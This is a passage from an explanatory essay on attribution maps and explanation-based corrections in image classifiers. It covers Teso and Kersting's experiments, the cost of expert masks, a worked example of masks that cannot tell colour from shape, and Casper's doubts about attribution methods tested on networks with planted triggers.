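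The user only uses the map here to communicate with the program. Training never optimizes the map, so the model isn't rewarded for hiding a dependence from it. The copies instead teach the model through its behaviour, much as Heo and colleagues' perturbations do. The weakness is that the user corrects only what the explanation shows her, so she won't mark the tag if LIME doesn't highlight it.

Teso and Kersting trained a network on clothing images in which a grey patch gave away the label. Without corrections, the network was 48% accurate once the patches were random. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised accuracy to 82%, and adding more copies raised it above the 85% reached with the Ross penalty. A program supplied these corrections, though, and Teso and Kersting assumed they were always right and complete. They note that real corrections may be noisy, especially those from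 non-experts, and suggest giving the altered copies less weight.

Teso and Kersting had 17 students watch a learner, but the students didn't correct it. The learner made the same predictions in all three sessions, and only the explanations differed. Without explanations, 35% of the students thought it had learned the right rule. With explanations that settled on the right rule, 65% did, and with explanations that never did, 12%. Teso and Kersting take this as evidence that explanations adjust trust appropriately, which holds if the explanations are faithful. But since the explanations alone changed the students' trust, a plausible but false map would presumably have persuaded them too.

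Real masks take a lot of work to make. For the Covid team, crowdworkers outlined nearly 3,000 X-rays. Ghitu and colleagues report that their method can work with masks on 20% of the training images, and they found that mask quality mattered more than quantity. A set of 20,000 X-rays would still need 4,000 masks, which would take a radiologist about 67 hours at one minute each. Crowdworkers are cheaper but may not know which parts of a lung matter.

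Experts can also disagree, and a program has to combine their marks into one mask. Suppose two doctors mark the same pixel, one as irrelevant (1) and the other as possibly relevant (0). Averaging gives 0.5. Ross and colleagues' loss multiplies the gradient by the mask before squaring, so the penalty on that pixel falls to a quarter of its full strength. In Ghitu and colleagues' experiments, enlarging masks over relevant features did the most damage, so it seems safer to mask only what every doctor considers irrelevant. But then a shortcut goes unpenalized if even one doctor thinks it might be a sign of disease.

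### What a mask cannot express

Even a perfect mask that every doctor agrees on marks only a region, which was probably the problem with the coloured digits. Suppose one clinic dyed cancerous skin lesions before photographing them. A lesion's colour would then predict cancer in the training images but not elsewhere, while its shape would still be a real sign of disease. A mask can't mark the shape without also marking the colour, because both are in the same pixels.

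Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the redness of the lesion's centre and edge. One network uses the overall colour, and another uses the contrast between centre and edge, which stands in for shape:

$$f_{colour} = p_1 + p_2, \qquad f_{shape} = p_1 - p_2$$

The two networks' gradients are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. For a mask with values $A_1$ and $A_2$, the squared penalty is $A_1^2 + A_2^2$ for both networks, so no mask can favour the right one. Masking the lesion penalizes colour and shape equally, and leaving it unmasked permits both. A map that shows plus and minus signs would distinguish the networks, but a mask cannot specify which sign a gradient should have.

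The doctor could express her correction by changing the image. Dye that adds $\delta$ to both values raises $f_{colour}$ by $2\delta$ and leaves $f_{shape}$ unchanged. If she trains the network on dyed and undyed copies with the same label, she teaches it directly that the dye doesn't matter. CAIPI could do this if its interface let her mark "colour" instead of a region.

### Would testing find the same faults?

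The interpretability researcher Stephen Casper doubts that attribution maps are much use to engineers. A map describes what a model responds to in one particular input, so it gives little guidance about very different inputs. For the inputs engineers already have, he argues, they could learn the same things by running the model on a test set and checking which features go with which behaviour.

Casper also reports a benchmark of 16 attribution methods on networks with a planted trigger, a small pattern that changes the network's answer. All but one method nearly always did worse than a blank map, as measured by average distance from a map of the trigger alone. This measure can score useful maps poorly. If the trigger covers 1% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.01. A map that highlights the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.02 has an average error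 of about 0.02, even though a person would spot the trigger at once. Casper grants that a map can be informative without beating the blank one, but points out that a map could beat it by highlighting a single correct pixel and nothing else.

The user studies partly support Casper. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found that maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did. But Arora and colleagues' experiment is closer to the comparison Casper has in mind, because even the group without highlights could test any edit. People who could see integrated gradients highlights lowered BERT's confidence by about 6 points more than people who could only test edits. So maps can add something to testing, although most of the extra help disappeared when the highlights were removed, and a plain list of words helped more than the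 maps did.

Quintin Pope in effect replies to this when he argues that maps require little enough computation to be used to supervise a whole training run. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Changing each one separately to measure its effect would take 150,528 extra runs of the network, which nobody could do at every training step. One backward pass gives the gradient for all of them.

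This is a good answer about the computation required, but a weaker one about the work required of people. A training run with 20,000 images and 10 passes through the data produces 200,000 maps, and no doctor will look at more than a tiny fraction of them. The program can check the rest only against faults that someone has already marked. For those faults, training on changed inputs is a serious alternative, and it did better on Heo and colleagues' skin lesion data with about the same amount of computation.

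Maps therefore seem most useful for suggesting what to test, as Atrey and colleagues concluded about game-playing agents. A doctor might never think to cover the corner of an X-ray if a map hadn't faintly highlighted it. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same network with an undisclosed shortcut and the same number of hours to test it on any images they liked. Only one group would also receive maps.
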